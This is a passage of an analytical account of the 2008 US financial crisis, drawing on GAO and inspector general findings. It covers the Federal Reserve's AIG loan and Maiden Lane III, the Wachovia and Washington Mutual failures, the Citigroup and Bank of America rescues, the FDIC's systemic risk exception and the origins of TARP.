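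GAO concludes the Fed could have eased the time pressure by starting the search for private money sooner and gathering the information lenders would want. New York Fed officials said they had focused much of their attention since March on watching the four large investment banks.

### The failed private loan

Over the weekend of 13 and 14 September, AIG negotiated with private equity firms, other insurers and foreign governments' investment funds while Geithner and Paulson were occupied with Lehman. One group offered a $30 billion package, but $20 billion of it depended on a credit line from the Fed. AIG's board rejected the offer. Two possible investors told GAO that such a deal would normally take at least four weeks.

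On Saturday morning Fed officials told AIG executives not to be optimistic about a section 13(3) loan, and a New York Fed official warned staff against giving other firms or regulators the impression that the Fed was taking responsibility for AIG. In private, staff were already examining what collateral AIG could offer.

Officials say they relied on assurances that others would handle the problem, which three bank chiefs at the Lehman meetings apparently gave. New York Fed officials also testified that the state insurance regulators and the Office of Thrift Supervision had told them a private solution was available. The state regulators deny this, and Fed officials told GAO that they had not consulted the Office about AIG's condition because there was no time. The assurances were a weak reason to wait, because the Fed's emails that weekend described AIG's trouble finding money.

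On Monday, after Lehman's bankruptcy, Geithner asked two investment banks to arrange a private loan, saying that government help was not an option. The banks planned to raise $75 billion, $5 billion from each of 15 institutions. The rating agencies downgraded AIG the same day. By late evening Geithner was willing to consider a public contribution, which a former Treasury official put at $40 billion, but the banks still could not arrange a loan. One of them told GAO that AIG needed more cash than its collateral was worth. New York Fed officials thought the banks were mainly protecting their own finances.

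### The $85 billion loan

On a call on Tuesday morning, Paulson, Bernanke and Geithner agreed that the Fed's Board should approve a loan to AIG. Staff had not completed a written recommendation. The loan's terms were harsher in most respects than those the banks had planned.

| | Banks' plan | Fed loan, September 2008 | Fed loan, from November 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $75bn | $85bn | $60bn |
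| Length | 18 months | 2 years | 5 years |
| Interest on money borrowed | LIBOR + 6.5 points | LIBOR + 8.5 points | LIBOR + 3 points |
| Yearly charge on the unused part | none | 8.5% | 0.75% |
| Initial fee | 5% | 2% | not applicable |

LIBOR was a benchmark for the interest rates banks charged one another on loans. The contract treated it as at least 3.5 percent, so AIG would pay at least 12 percent on whatever it borrowed. Even if AIG had borrowed nothing, it would have owed about $7.2 billion a year.

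The New York Fed said on its website that it had taken the interest rate from the banks' plan. ITIJ's *AIG bailout criticised* reports that Neil Barofsky, the inspector general for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), repeated this in a 2009 audit. Two years later GAO found that the Fed's rate was two percentage points higher than the plan's. Officials said an adviser had added the two points because lending to AIG had become riskier after Lehman's bankruptcy. They could not explain the charge on unused money, but said they had wanted onerous terms so that AIG would repay quickly and look for private lenders.

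As a condition of the loan, the government also took a 79.9 percent stake in AIG, held in a trust for the benefit of the US Treasury. Starr International, an AIG shareholder, later challenged that condition in court. AIG's directors met at 5 p.m. and objected to the interest rate and the stake. In a ten-minute call, New York Fed officials told AIG that the terms were not negotiable, that it was free to refuse and that it had to decide by 8 p.m. Ten of the 11 directors voted to accept.

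### Why officials treated AIG differently from Lehman

Fed and Treasury officials expected AIG's failure to do much more damage than Lehman's. AIG insured households and businesses around the world, and many banks depended on its swaps to protect them against losses on CDOs. It also borrowed in the commercial paper market, which was already in trouble. Officials feared that if the parent company filed for bankruptcy, insurance regulators in many countries would seize its subsidiaries.

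A former state insurance official had warned the New York Fed that seizures of the insurance companies were highly likely. But several other state officials told GAO that the parent's bankruptcy would not have required them to act as long as the insurance companies were solvent, and they expected the companies to be solvent. When the insurance group Conseco filed for bankruptcy in 2002, state regulators monitored its insurance companies rather than seizing them.

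Officials used little quantitative analysis to judge the danger AIG's failure would pose to the financial system. GAO found one such analysis from that weekend, which used past returns on AIG's shares and concluded that AIG was not systemically important. New York Fed officials pointed out that it predated Lehman's bankruptcy, and said they would have reassessed the danger from AIG if Lehman had survived. A former AIG executive thought the Fed would have let AIG fail if its crisis had come first. So the decisions on Lehman and AIG differed in good part because of their order and what officials had seen markets do on Monday.

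Bernanke has also maintained that AIG, unlike Lehman, had enough collateral for a loan. AIG pledged a substantial part of its assets, most importantly its shares in its insurance companies. The insurance companies did not pledge their own assets or guarantee the loan, because officials wanted them to keep enough capital to pay policyholders. The Fed would therefore recover its money only if AIG could sell the subsidiaries for more than they owed.

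Nobody had carefully valued those subsidiaries. The New York Fed had never valued collateral of this kind, and it hired advisers to do so only after the Board had approved the loan. Until then it had relied on AIG and on the people trying to arrange private financing. Over the weekend, AIG had asked $25 billion for its property and casualty business, which the possible buyer found too expensive. Another group had offered $10 billion for 52 percent of two life insurers, which implied that the two together were worth about $19 billion. These figures suggest that the subsidiaries were worth tens of billions of dollars, but not that they would cover $85 billion.

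The Board's records mention the collateral but do not document the New York Fed's finding that it was satisfactory. Officials told GAO that the Fed does not assemble support for such findings when it makes emergency loans, and that everyone involved understood the evidence at the time. Alvarez had said much the same about Lehman, where the informal understanding was that the collateral was too small. The advisers later valued AIG's collateral assuming that AIG would stay in business. That assumption was reasonable once the Fed had decided to keep AIG in business, but Lehman's assets would also have been worth more if valued that way.

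### How $85 billion became $182.3 billion

The loan kept AIG out of bankruptcy but added to its debts. AIG had drawn almost half of the money by 25 September, and its borrowing peaked at $72.3 billion on 22 October. Officials expected AIG to announce a large quarterly loss on 10 November and feared that another downgrade would follow. They planned a second rescue for the same day. ITIJ quotes Barofsky's conclusion that the original terms had "inadequately addressed AIG's long term liquidity concerns". New York Fed officials and AIG told GAO they had known from the start that the loan would need restructuring. Board officials in Washington said they had thought the loan was enough until markets got worse.

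TARP now allowed the Treasury to buy shares in AIG, and AIG used the proceeds to pay down the Fed's loan. AIG lost $61.7 billion in the last quarter of 2008, then the largest quarterly loss in American corporate history. The Treasury committed more money in the spring of 2009. The $182.3 billion that the Treasury and the Fed eventually made available consisted of the following.

| Commitment | $bn |
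|---|---|
| Fed credit line, at the lower limit set in November 2008 | 60.0 |
| Fed loan to Maiden Lane II, for mortgage securities from AIG's securities lending | 22.5 |
| Fed loan to Maiden Lane III, for CDOs covered by AIG's swaps | 30.0 |
| Treasury purchase of AIG shares, November 2008 | 40.0 |
| Treasury commitment to buy more shares, April 2009 | 29.8 |
| Total | 182.3 |

AIG did not use all the money made available to it. It repaid the credit line in January 2011, and the Treasury sold its last AIG shares in December 2012. The Treasury put the combined gain for itself and the Fed at $22.7 billion. Part of the money that repaid the Fed came from the Treasury, so the gain does not prove that the collateral was sufficient in September 2008. Without that money and the easier terms, AIG might have failed while it still owed the Fed tens of billions of dollars.

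### Maiden Lane III and payment at par

By early November AIG had handed about $30 billion of collateral to the buyers of its swaps, much of it money borrowed from the Fed. It would have to hand over more each time the prices of the CDOs insured by the swaps fell further. The New York Fed decided to end the swaps by buying those CDOs.

The New York Fed set up a company, Maiden Lane III, and funded it with a $24.3 billion loan and $5 billion from AIG, which AIG borrowed from its Fed credit line. Maiden Lane III bought each CDO at its estimated market value, and the seller kept the collateral it already held from AIG and cancelled the swap. For example, a bank holding a CDO with a face value of $1 billion and a market value of $600 million would sell it for $600 million and keep $400 million in collateral. The counterparties therefore ended up with almost exactly the face value of their CDOs,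 although Maiden Lane III paid less than that.

| What the 16 counterparties received | $bn |
|---|---|
| Collateral AIG had paid for itself | 14.8 |
| Collateral AIG had paid for with Fed loans | 20.2 |
| Payments from Maiden Lane III | 27.1 |
| Total | 62.1 |

GAO calculated that the New York Fed had financed about $47 billion of this, or 76 percent. Mind Over Market's *Audit* (2009) gives figures from Barofsky's audit, in which the largest combined totals of collateral and payments were $16.5 billion for Société Générale, $14 billion for Goldman Sachs, $8.5 billion for Deutsche Bank and $6.2 billion for Merrill Lynch.

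The New York Fed's advisers had estimated that if American house prices fell 56 percent from their peak, the portfolio would lose 57 percent of its face value. That would leave about $26.7 billion, still more than the Fed's loan, and AIG's $5 billion would absorb the first losses. No one had tested AIG's insurance companies nearly as carefully in September.

The New York Fed had considered a plan in which the counterparties would also lend to Maiden Lane III and bear losses after AIG. That would have protected the Fed better and might have reduced its loan, but an adviser thought the negotiations could take a year or more. Officials rejected the plan without discussing it with the counterparties. They also rejected a plan to move the swaps into a new company and leave the CDOs with their owners, because it would have required a guarantee that they thought the Fed had no power to give.

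The New York Fed relied on private advisers, some of which had ties to the counterparties. At the end of 2008, Merrill Lynch owned about 44 percent of the common stock of BlackRock, which managed Maiden Lane III's portfolio. New York Fed officials told GAO that they had not considered such cross-ownership but did not find it worrying in itself. The advisers' contracts restricted information sharing, but for about 16 months the New York Fed had no system for tracking the conflicts of interest it had agreed to waive. GAO treated this as a weakness in managing conflicts, not as evidence that anyone had distorted the prices.

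### The attempt to negotiate discounts

The Board approved Maiden Lane III expecting the counterparties to accept less than par. An adviser had prepared three ways of calculating a discount, which would have saved $1.1 billion, $1.3 billion or $6.4 billion. New York Fed officials say they called eight of the 16 counterparties on 5 and 6 November and gave them until the end of the next day to make an offer. The script for the calls included a request for a "compelling offer" and a reminder of how much the firms had gained from AIG's rescue. One firm was willing to give up 2 percent if all the others did the same. On Friday evening, Geithner and the Fed's vice chairman decided, on the staff's advice, to go ahead without discounts.

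The counterparties told GAO about a weaker effort to get discounts. Of the 14 that could describe the talks, only five said the New York Fed had asked them for a discount. Two of the five said officials had implied that they might not get help in the future if they refused, but the officials deny implying this. One counterparty was still considering what to offer when the New York Fed dropped the request.

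Officials had several reasons for giving up on discounts. They supervised some of the counterparties and did not want to coerce them. They also wanted to treat all the firms alike, and a French regulator had told them that French banks could not legally accept less than par unless AIG went bankrupt. But a French banking official told GAO that a bank's liability would depend on the circumstances, including whether all creditors shared the discount. The New York Fed did no legal analysis of its own, and Geithner later testified that French law had not been decisive.

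The New York Fed's better reason for paying the counterparties in full was its lack of bargaining power. In September the Fed had lent AIG tens of billions of dollars to avoid a bankruptcy, so the counterparties could assume it would not allow one in November. Their contracts entitled them to full payment if the CDOs defaulted. The New York Fed also had only days to negotiate before AIG announced its loss, and its officials thought a downgrade of AIG would cost more than the largest discount they could hope to get.

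Still, the firms had more to gain from the deal than the New York Fed's reasoning implied. It said that paying par was appropriate because AIG, with government support, would honour its swaps. But on 7 November insurance against AIG's own default cost about 43 times as much as at the start of the year, and some counterparties told GAO that they had worried about AIG failing. Their positions also differed widely. On 24 October AIG's collateral covered 44 percent of one counterparty's losses on its CDOs and 197 percent of another's. In the advisers' worst scenario, one firm's CDOs would lose 75 percent of their value and another's would lose 1 percent. Paying everyone par was worth most to the firms with the least protection. Those firms were also the most likely to have accepted a discount in separate negotiations, which the New York Fed said it had no time to hold.

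O'Hara (2009), in *TARP Watchdog*, reports Barofsky's finding that the New York Fed had made only "limited efforts to negotiate concessions". Calculated Risk (2009), in *TARP Watchdog*, quotes his conclusion that its strategy "offered little opportunity for success" and that the Fed's assistance had "effectively transferred tens of billions of dollars of cash" to the counterparties. The Fed rejected the criticism, according to Central Banking's *Fed counters criticisms of AIG rescue*. GAO was less critical, finding that the Fed had acted broadly within the law. But it also found that the New York Fed's design had probably required it to lend more, and that the New York Fed had stopped asking for discounts before some firms had answered.

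Barofsky was right about where the money went, but a discount would have changed the amount only modestly. A 2 percent cut on $62.1 billion is about $1.2 billion, and the adviser's largest figure for a discount was about a tenth of the total. The decision on 16 September to keep AIG out of bankruptcy gave the counterparties most of their protection.

### What AIG left out of its filings

AIG's shares still traded publicly, so it had to report important contracts to the SEC. After an early filing misstated details of the Fed's loan, AIG agreed to consult the New York Fed before filing again. The New York Fed had told the counterparties that it would not disclose their identities. In November 2008 its lawyers argued that AIG did not yet need to file one of the Maiden Lane III contracts. When AIG went ahead with the filing, they urged it to leave out Schedule A, an attachment that listed each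 CDO with its counterparty, valuation and collateral.

AIG filed the contract in December without the schedule. SEC staff noticed and told the company to publish it or ask for confidential treatment. AIG asked for confidential treatment, and the New York Fed helped write its arguments. The reasons given publicly were that the details were commercially sensitive and of little use to investors, and that traders who knew which assets Maiden Lane III owned could bid less for them, at taxpayers' expense.

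New York Fed staff gave other reasons in internal correspondence. They wrote that disclosure could attract lawsuits and FOIA requests, and that asking the SEC to protect the whole schedule might be a good negotiating tactic. GAO also found a concern that Congress could request anything AIG filed with the SEC, and that the material might then become public. The New York Fed asked whether SEC staff could read the schedule at the New York Fed's offices. The SEC refused, but let AIG deliver the schedule by hand to a single official.

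The New York Fed's outside lawyers also had AIG remove from a draft filing the statement that its counterparties had "received 100 percent of the par value" of their CDOs. The lawyers had a technical point, because Maiden Lane III had paid market value, and after some financing costs and lost interest the counterparties received slightly less than par. But the statement made clear what the counterparties had ended up with, and AIG could have corrected it by adding a few words about the collateral. Without it, investors had to add the collateral to the payments to work out the total.

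AIG began to release information from the schedule, including the counterparties' names, in March 2009. In May the SEC ruled that the names, the collateral and the CDOs' losses in value had to be public, but let AIG withhold the details that identified most of the individual securities.

In January 2010, emails about the filings became public and made the New York Fed's part in them a national controversy. On 25 January, Darrell Issa, the senior Republican on the House Oversight Committee, published a staff report, *Public Disclosure As a Last Resort*, which accused the Fed of a cover-up. Two days later, after a hearing on AIG, Issa released the full schedule, and AIG soon filed it with the SEC.

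The New York Fed argued that AIG had made its own decisions, and that a large lender would naturally want to check what a borrower said about their joint business. GAO largely agreed. It called the New York Fed's involvement influential but not controlling, and noted that AIG had refused some of its requests. SEC staff found no grounds for enforcement action over the deleted sentence. GAO also found no evidence that the New York Fed had pressed AIG to withhold information to hide the counterparties' identities or the fact that many were foreign.

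This clears the New York Fed of directing AIG's filings, but the comparison with a private lender is limited because the New York Fed was spending public money and had to account to Congress for it. Its staff were worried about requests from Congress and the public as well as about the price of CDOs. The concern about prices was a reason to keep the individual securities secret until Maiden Lane III had sold them, but a much weaker reason to withhold the counterparties' names and the total paid to each. The New York Fed itself was prepared to release the names and totals by the time the SEC was reviewing the request.

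On 31 March 2010 the New York Fed published the holdings of all three Maiden Lane companies. In 2011 its officials told GAO that they could not yet judge the effect on prices because large sales had not begun. They added that traders had called to say they were pleased to have the information. Maiden Lane III sold its last securities in 2012, and the New York Fed reported a net gain of about $6.6 billion. The Fed got its money back despite publishing the holdings, though secrecy might have brought a higher price.

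## Washington Mutual, Wachovia, Citigroup and Bank of America

Examiners had worked inside these four firms' banks for years, so officials had confidential supervisory information in the strict sense, including ratings that investors never saw. The FDIC could also take over a failing bank, whereas no agency could take over Lehman or AIG. Officials therefore started with better information and more options than they had with the investment banks.

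### Closing a bank at least cost

When a bank fails, its supervisor closes it and the FDIC becomes receiver, selling what it can and paying claims in the order set by law. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010) describes the usual methods. The FDIC can pay insured depositors itself and sell off the assets, move the insured deposits to another bank, or sell most of the business to a buyer. The last is the most common. The least-cost rule requires the FDIC to choose the method that costs its insurance fund the least. Domestic depositors rank ahead of bondholders, and shareholders come last.

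Suppose a bank fails with $75 billion of domestic deposits and $20 billion of bonds, and its assets sell for $85 billion. The depositors get all their money and the insurance fund loses nothing. The bondholders share the remaining $10 billion, half of what they are owed. Paying them in full would cost the fund $10 billion, which the law forbids unless officials invoke the systemic risk exception.

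Washington Mutual, which had $307 billion of assets, failed on 25 September 2008 in the largest bank failure in the FDIC's history. It had lent heavily through payment-option mortgages, which let borrowers pay less than the interest due and add the rest to their debt. After Lehman's bankruptcy, depositors withdrew billions of dollars in eight days. The Office of Thrift Supervision then closed the bank in the ordinary way, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan the same day for $1.9 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. Secrecy about the bidding raised the price, since JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, says in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Crisis and Panic* that he thought there was another bidder and would otherwise have offered a dollar.

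The insurance fund and the depositors lost nothing, but bondholders of the bank and its parent lost heavily. The FDIC never considered using the exception to protect them. Its chairman, Sheila Bair, defended this, saying Washington Mutual "was not a well-run institution", and Alvarez, the Fed's general counsel, agreed. Neel Kashkari, then a Treasury official, thought it was a mistake and "like playing with fire" in such an economy.

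The dispute was mainly about Wachovia, which suffered a run the day after Washington Mutual failed. Bair called that failure "practically a nonevent", while the lead examiner at Wachovia said that "the whole world changed". The timing of the run supports the examiner's view. But Wachovia held even more payment-option mortgages than Washington Mutual did, so its creditors had two reasons to leave. They had learned that these mortgages could bring down a bank and that the government would let bondholders lose money. Protecting Washington Mutual's bondholders would have removed only the second reason.

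### Two days to sell Wachovia

Wachovia was the country's fourth-largest banking group, with more than $780 billion of assets in its banks. The FDIC's *Use of Systemic Risk Exceptions for Individual Institutions during the Financial Crisis* reports that the agency lowered its internal outlook for Wachovia's main bank early in 2008, and that the OCC cut the bank's CAMELS rating to 3 in August.

The supervisors were worse at foreseeing a cash shortage. On 11 September Wachovia asked the Fed to let the parent company draw on its banks' funds. Fed staff thought its cash position was strong, called the request a "want" rather than a "need" and turned it down. They granted it eight days later. Wachovia was not much better informed. InsuranceNewsNet's *Fed Analyst Questioned '06 Deal By Wachovia* describes an internal study from that November, in which a Fed analyst found that the bank's team tracking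 the withdrawals had too few people and too little data.

On Friday 26 September, depositors withdrew $5.7 billion from Wachovia, or 1.4 percent of its domestic deposits, and other lenders refused to renew $1.1 billion of short-term loans. That evening Wachovia told the OCC that without a rescue it could not make the payments due on Monday morning.

Citigroup and Wells Fargo were both interested in buying Wachovia. Citigroup wanted government help from the start, but Wells Fargo at first considered buying the whole company without any. On Sunday Wells Fargo's chairman, Richard Kovacevich, told Wachovia's chief executive, Robert Steel, that he needed more time to examine the commercial property loans and could not bid before Monday unless the FDIC shared the losses. Steel (2010) testified that Bair then told him the FDIC believed no deal with either bank was possible without government assistance.

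The FDIC had three proposals to compare.

| Proposal from | Loans covered ($bn) | Losses the bank would bear | Losses the FDIC would bear | FDIC's estimate of its cost ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | 127.3 | First $2bn, then 20% | 80% of the rest, up to $20bn | 5.6 to 7.2 |
| Citigroup | 312 | First $30bn, plus $4bn a year for three years | Everything above that | 0 |
| Wachovia, staying independent | 200 | First $25bn | Losses above that | Judged costlier than Citigroup's |

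The estimate for Wells Fargo's bid implies that the FDIC expected losses of about $9 billion to $11 billion on that pool. Citigroup offered to bear up to $42 billion of losses on a larger pool and to give the FDIC $12 billion in preferred stock and warrants, so the FDIC estimated that Citigroup's bid would cost it nothing. That estimate assumed that Citigroup could absorb $42 billion, and the FDIC's losses under the bid had no limit. The New York Fed had lowered its own confidential rating of Citigroup from 2 to 3 in April, and Bair later admitted, "we didn't know how unstable Citigroup was at that point".

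Paulson stayed out of the decision because of his ties to Steel, a former Treasury undersecretary, but others at the Treasury pressed for a rescue. The Fed argued that mutual funds holding Wachovia's debt would have to sell other assets, and that short-term lending might nearly stop. Officials wanted to know which bondholders they would be protecting, but could not find out in time.

The FDIC's board voted early on Monday to recommend using the exception for the first time. Bair agreed only after the Treasury promised to fund any losses, and told the meeting, "I'm not completely comfortable with it". Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff wrote in *Governmental Rescues of "Too-Big-to-Fail" Financial Institutions* (2010) that the exception had "effectively codified" special treatment for the largest banks. Its first use fitted that description, since the FDIC had let nearly a dozen small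 banks fail earlier in 2008.

### Wells Fargo's second offer

On Thursday 2 October Wells Fargo offered $7 a share, or roughly $15 billion, for all of Wachovia and asked for no help from the FDIC. Citigroup had offered $1 a share, or about $2.2 billion, for the banking business alone. Wachovia's board accepted Wells Fargo's offer that night. Citigroup's chief executive, Vikram Pandit, asked Bair whether he could match the price and keep the FDIC's guarantee, but she refused, and the FDIC never paid anything.

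A tax change may partly explain Wells Fargo's new offer. On 30 September the Treasury had issued a notice that let the buyer of a bank deduct losses on the acquired bank's loans much faster. Wells Fargo said the notice was not a major factor, but Bair said Kovacevich told her at the time that it had been a factor. Although the offer cost the FDIC nothing, it could still have reduced tax revenue. The Treasury's inspector general found no sign that officials had timed the notice to help any particular deal, but he did find a legitimate argument that it had improperly changed the tax code, which only Congress may do.

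Kovacevich himself gave the simpler reason that his staff had finished examining the loans. That fits what he had told Steel on Sunday. Supervisors had years of examination reports on Wachovia, but those reports had not given a buyer enough confidence to name a price in two days.

The second offer therefore shows that officials were wrong about what a buyer would pay for Wachovia, but not that they could have avoided intervening. The bank had to open on Monday, and Treasury and FDIC officials told GAO that one measure of success was that it did open and met its obligations. Without Monday's announcement, Wells Fargo might have had nothing to bid for on Thursday. Officials mistakenly concluded that there were too few buyers, when the problem was that buyers had too little time. A guarantee lasting a few days, with the bidding left open, would have kept Wachovia operating at much less risk.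 Officials got something close to that by luck, because Citigroup and Wachovia had signed only a short exclusivity agreement and no final contract.

### How the exception came to cover bank debt generally

Two weeks later, officials used the exception for the whole banking system. Banks were struggling to borrow, and European governments had begun to guarantee their own banks' debts. The Treasury feared that lenders would move their money wherever protection was strongest. Officials debated the response for about ten days, mostly over the weekend of 11 and 12 October, according to the FDIC's *The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program*.

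On 14 October, the day the Treasury announced it would put TARP money into banks as capital, the FDIC said it would guarantee new unsecured debt issued by banks, their parent companies and some affiliates. It also removed the insurance limit on accounts that paid no interest, which many businesses use for payroll.

Most of these banks were healthy, and the parent companies had no insured deposits. The law let officials act if the least-cost rule would cause serious harm when applied to "an insured depository institution". The FDIC could then "take other action or provide assistance under this section". To fit the programme into those words, the agencies' lawyers argued as follows:

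1. "An institution" can mean one or more institutions, so officials could make a finding about banks in general without examining any particular bank.
2. "Other action" is something different from "assistance under this section". The section's limits on assistance, such as the rule that an open bank must be in trouble to receive it, therefore do not apply to other action.

GAO found some support for the first step, since nothing in the law's history ruled it out. It had more doubts about the second, because Congress had used "action" and "assistance" interchangeably elsewhere in the section and had passed the 1991 law largely to restrict such help. Under the agencies' reading, any aid that the section forbids as "assistance" becomes lawful as "other action", so the limits have no effect. The FDIC did not always read the law this way. Before it helped Citigroup, it determined that Citigroup's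 banks were in trouble.

The agencies replied that in May 2009 Congress had let the FDIC charge parent companies for losses under the exception, and had not forbidden helping those companies. They also argued that courts should defer to agencies on unclear laws, a doctrine the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. GAO did not call the programme unlawful, but asked Congress to clarify the exception. GAO's objection to the second step is hard to answer, because Congress would have had no reason to write detailed limits if officials could avoid them by renaming the help.

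*The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program* (Davison, 2019) reports that the FDIC guaranteed about $350 billion of debt at the peak and that the programme's fees exceeded its losses. By the end of 2009 it had collected $11.0 billion and faced claims of $6.6 billion. Almost all the claims came from the deposit guarantee, which had brought in only $639 million, so in effect the large banks that issued guaranteed debt paid for the failures of small ones.

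The FDIC automatically enrolled every eligible institution in its debt guarantee program so that taking part would not look like a sign of weakness. Supervisors then privately told some institutions that they could not issue guaranteed debt. Weak supervisory ratings were one reason for exclusion. If a bank issued no guaranteed debt, investors could not tell whether it had chosen not to or its supervisor had forbidden it.

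### Citigroup in November

In February 2008 the OCC told Citigroup's management in a letter that it had taken "untenable risks for the sake of profitability". Investors did not see that letter, or the lower rating that followed in April, until the inquiry commission published them. Citigroup received $25 billion of TARP capital in October, but its shares fell 73 percent from the start of November to the 20th.

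The next day Citigroup's managers told supervisors that losing 7.2 percent of its deposits would use up its spare cash. Their stress estimates assumed that depositors would withdraw about 2 percent a day, which gave the bank less than four days. Supervisors expected it to run out of money in the second half of the following week. Citigroup was still reporting that it was well capitalised, as Wachovia had done.

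The agencies agreed that Citigroup's failure would endanger the financial system, but they had little evidence about who would be hurt. The Fed estimated that the most exposed bank would lose about 2.6 percent of its core capital, which it could easily bear. Officials worried more about confidence, especially among foreign depositors, who had more than $500 billion in Citigroup and would rank below domestic ones if it failed. After Lehman, officials had good reason not to be reassured by small direct exposures. But both the agencies and Citigroup had trouble producing detailed information about its counterparties. Barofsky, TARP's inspector general, concluded in 2011 that officials had relied as much on instinct and fear of the unknown as on objective criteria. Bair told investigators that the FDIC had accepted the New York Fed's warning about global markets because it had no information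 of its own to check the warning against.

Bair disagreed with the Fed and the Treasury about Citigroup's condition and who was to blame for it. In a 2012 memoir, she argues that the OCC and the New York Fed treated the bank as healthier than it was, and that its losses came from bad management and excessive risk, not just from the panic. Fed and Treasury officials gave priority to reassuring its creditors. The memoir gives her side of a long dispute between agencies, but the OCC's letter supports her criticism of management. At the FDIC board's meeting on Sunday 23 November, members discussed whether to require changes in Citigroup's management or its supervisory ratings. The rescue restricted pay and dividends but left Pandit in charge.

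The agencies announced the rescue at 11 that night. The Treasury invested another $20 billion in Citigroup, and the government guaranteed a pool of about $306 billion of its loans and securities. Citigroup would bear the first $37 billion of losses and 10 percent of the rest. The Treasury would then pay up to $5 billion and the FDIC up to the next $10 billion, after which the New York Fed would lend against the remaining assets. If the pool had lost $50 billion, Citigroup would have borne $38.3 billion, the Treasury $5 billion and the FDIC $6.7 billion.

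Officials agreed to guarantee Citigroup's assets before anyone had settled which assets were covered, and the final list took almost a year. They had set Citigroup's share of the losses at $37 billion because they expected losses of about that size. By the end of September 2009, Citigroup had recorded $5.3 billion in losses. The agreement was meant to last for years, but even this early figure suggests how rough the estimate was. The guarantee never paid out, and the government kept stock it had received as a fee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures*.

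Citigroup's shares rose 58 percent on Monday but fell to $1.02 in March 2009. The rescue stopped the run but did not persuade investors that the bank was sound.

### Bank of America and Merrill Lynch

Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch on the weekend Lehman failed. Shareholders of both companies approved the merger on 5 December. By then Bank of America's managers had internal forecasts that Merrill would lose billions of dollars in the quarter, but they had not told the shareholders. In mid-December the forecast loss reached about $12 billion after tax.

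On 17 December Lewis, the chief executive, told Paulson that the bank was thinking of invoking the contract's material adverse change clause, which lets a buyer withdraw or renegotiate if the target's condition worsens badly. Officials feared the markets' reaction if the bank tried this. They also doubted that it would win in court, reasonably, since courts had hardly ever released a buyer on such grounds. Bank of America completed the purchase on 31 December.

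Bank of America disclosed on 16 January that Merrill had lost $15.5 billion in the quarter. The same day, the government announced another $20 billion of capital and a guarantee on $118 billion of assets. This time officials knew in advance when the bad news would come out, and they prepared the rescue before any run began. The FDIC limited its own share of the losses to $2.5 billion because most of the likely losses were in Merrill rather than in Bank of America's insured banks. If losses had reached the officials' maximum of $81 billion, the New York Fed would have had to finance about $54 billion of them.

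The FDIC and the Fed both recommended the exception, but the Treasury Secretary never made the formal determination and the guarantee never took effect. Bank of America still paid $425 million to end the arrangement, in recognition that the announcement had helped it. Officials announced five uses of the exception in 2008 and 2009, but by April 2010 the Secretary had made only three determinations, and Citigroup's came almost two months after the announcement. An announcement could calm creditors and lead them to expect rescues just as a determination could, but the law's safeguards, including notice to Congress and GAO's review, applied only to a determination. GAO considered this a gap in the law and suggested that Congress require the Treasury to explain any delay or failure to make a determination.

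### What Lewis was told

Lewis testified to the office of Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, in February 2009. He said Paulson had warned him that the government would remove the bank's management and board if the bank tried to back out of the merger. The minutes of a board meeting on 22 December record the same warning.

Paulson confirmed that he had given Lewis the warning. According to a letter Cuomo sent to Congress in April, Paulson first said he had done so at Bernanke's request. In July, Paulson told the House Oversight Committee that the words were his own. Bernanke had testified in June that he had neither threatened Lewis nor asked anyone else to. But the committee had obtained an email that Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, wrote on 20 December after talking to Bernanke. Lacker wrote that Bernanke planned to make clear that management would be gone if the bank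 backed out and then needed help. A lender may fairly set such a condition on future aid, but Lewis could easily have heard it as a threat.

The testimony about disclosure conflicts too. Lewis told Cuomo's investigators that Paulson had said officials did not want a public disclosure. Paulson said they had been discussing when the Treasury would have to disclose its own commitments. In June Lewis told the House committee that nobody had asked him to withhold anything the bank thought it had to disclose.

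### Supervisory secrecy and the duty to disclose

American securities law requires a company that asks shareholders to vote to disclose the facts that matter to their decision, though it does not require companies to announce all bad news immediately. Banks usually try to reconcile this duty with supervisory secrecy by publishing the facts behind a supervisor's opinion but not the opinion. For example, Wachovia could report its loan losses in the summer of 2008, but not that the OCC had lowered its rating because of them. This is only a partial solution, because investors would also have wanted to know what the examiners thought.

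Before 5 December, Bank of America had no excuse under secrecy rules for withholding Merrill's losses, because they were business facts rather than supervisory findings and officials had not yet asked the bank to do anything. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the bank because its proxy statement to shareholders did not disclose that Merrill could pay up to $5.8 billion in bonuses. A judge rejected a $33 million settlement as too small, then approved one of $150 million in 2010. Investors who sued over the undisclosed losses and bonuses settled for $2.43 billion in 2012.

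After 17 December the conflict was real. If the bank had published the losses alone, it might have started a run. To reassure creditors, it would also have had to reveal the promise of aid, which officials had not formally approved and the bank had no authority to announce. Lewis asked for the promise in writing. He told his directors by email on 22 December that Paulson had refused, because any substantive letter would have to be made public, which nobody wanted. The bank therefore completed the merger relying on a spoken promise, and investigators had to work out what officials had said from emails, minutes and participants' memories.

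## Congress and the $700 billion rescue law

The Treasury's capital for Citigroup and Bank of America came from TARP, which Congress created on 3 October 2008. Over the previous six months, officials had rescued firms mostly under existing powers. Swagel (2009), an economist at the Treasury during the crisis, describes why officials then asked for a law.

On 17 September, the day after the Fed agreed to lend to AIG, Paulson told his staff that the next step had to be simple enough for markets to understand, overwhelming in size and explicitly endorsed by Congress. He would neither ask the Fed to carry out a mass rescue of banks nor look for a loophole, such as reinterpreting a July law that had authorised $300 billion for refinancing home loans. The legal scholars Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, give a more practical reason for going to Congress: the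 crisis needed more money than the Fed could supply. The Fed could also only lend, and Treasury staff had thought since the spring that what the banks really lacked was capital.

Paulson applied his rule about Congress to the main programme but not to every rescue measure. Two days later the Treasury used its existing emergency fund to guarantee money market funds without a vote in Congress.

### The memo of April 2008

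After the sale of Bear Stearns, Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a contingency plan for a collapse of the financial system. They called it "Break the Glass", as on a fire alarm. Bank Director's *Break the Glass* reports that they and Paulson took it to Bernanke's office in April. They listed four ways to help banks that were short of capital:

1. Buy the banks' bad mortgage assets.
2. Insure those assets against loss.
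3. Buy shares in the banks.
4. Refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans, so that fewer borrowers would default.

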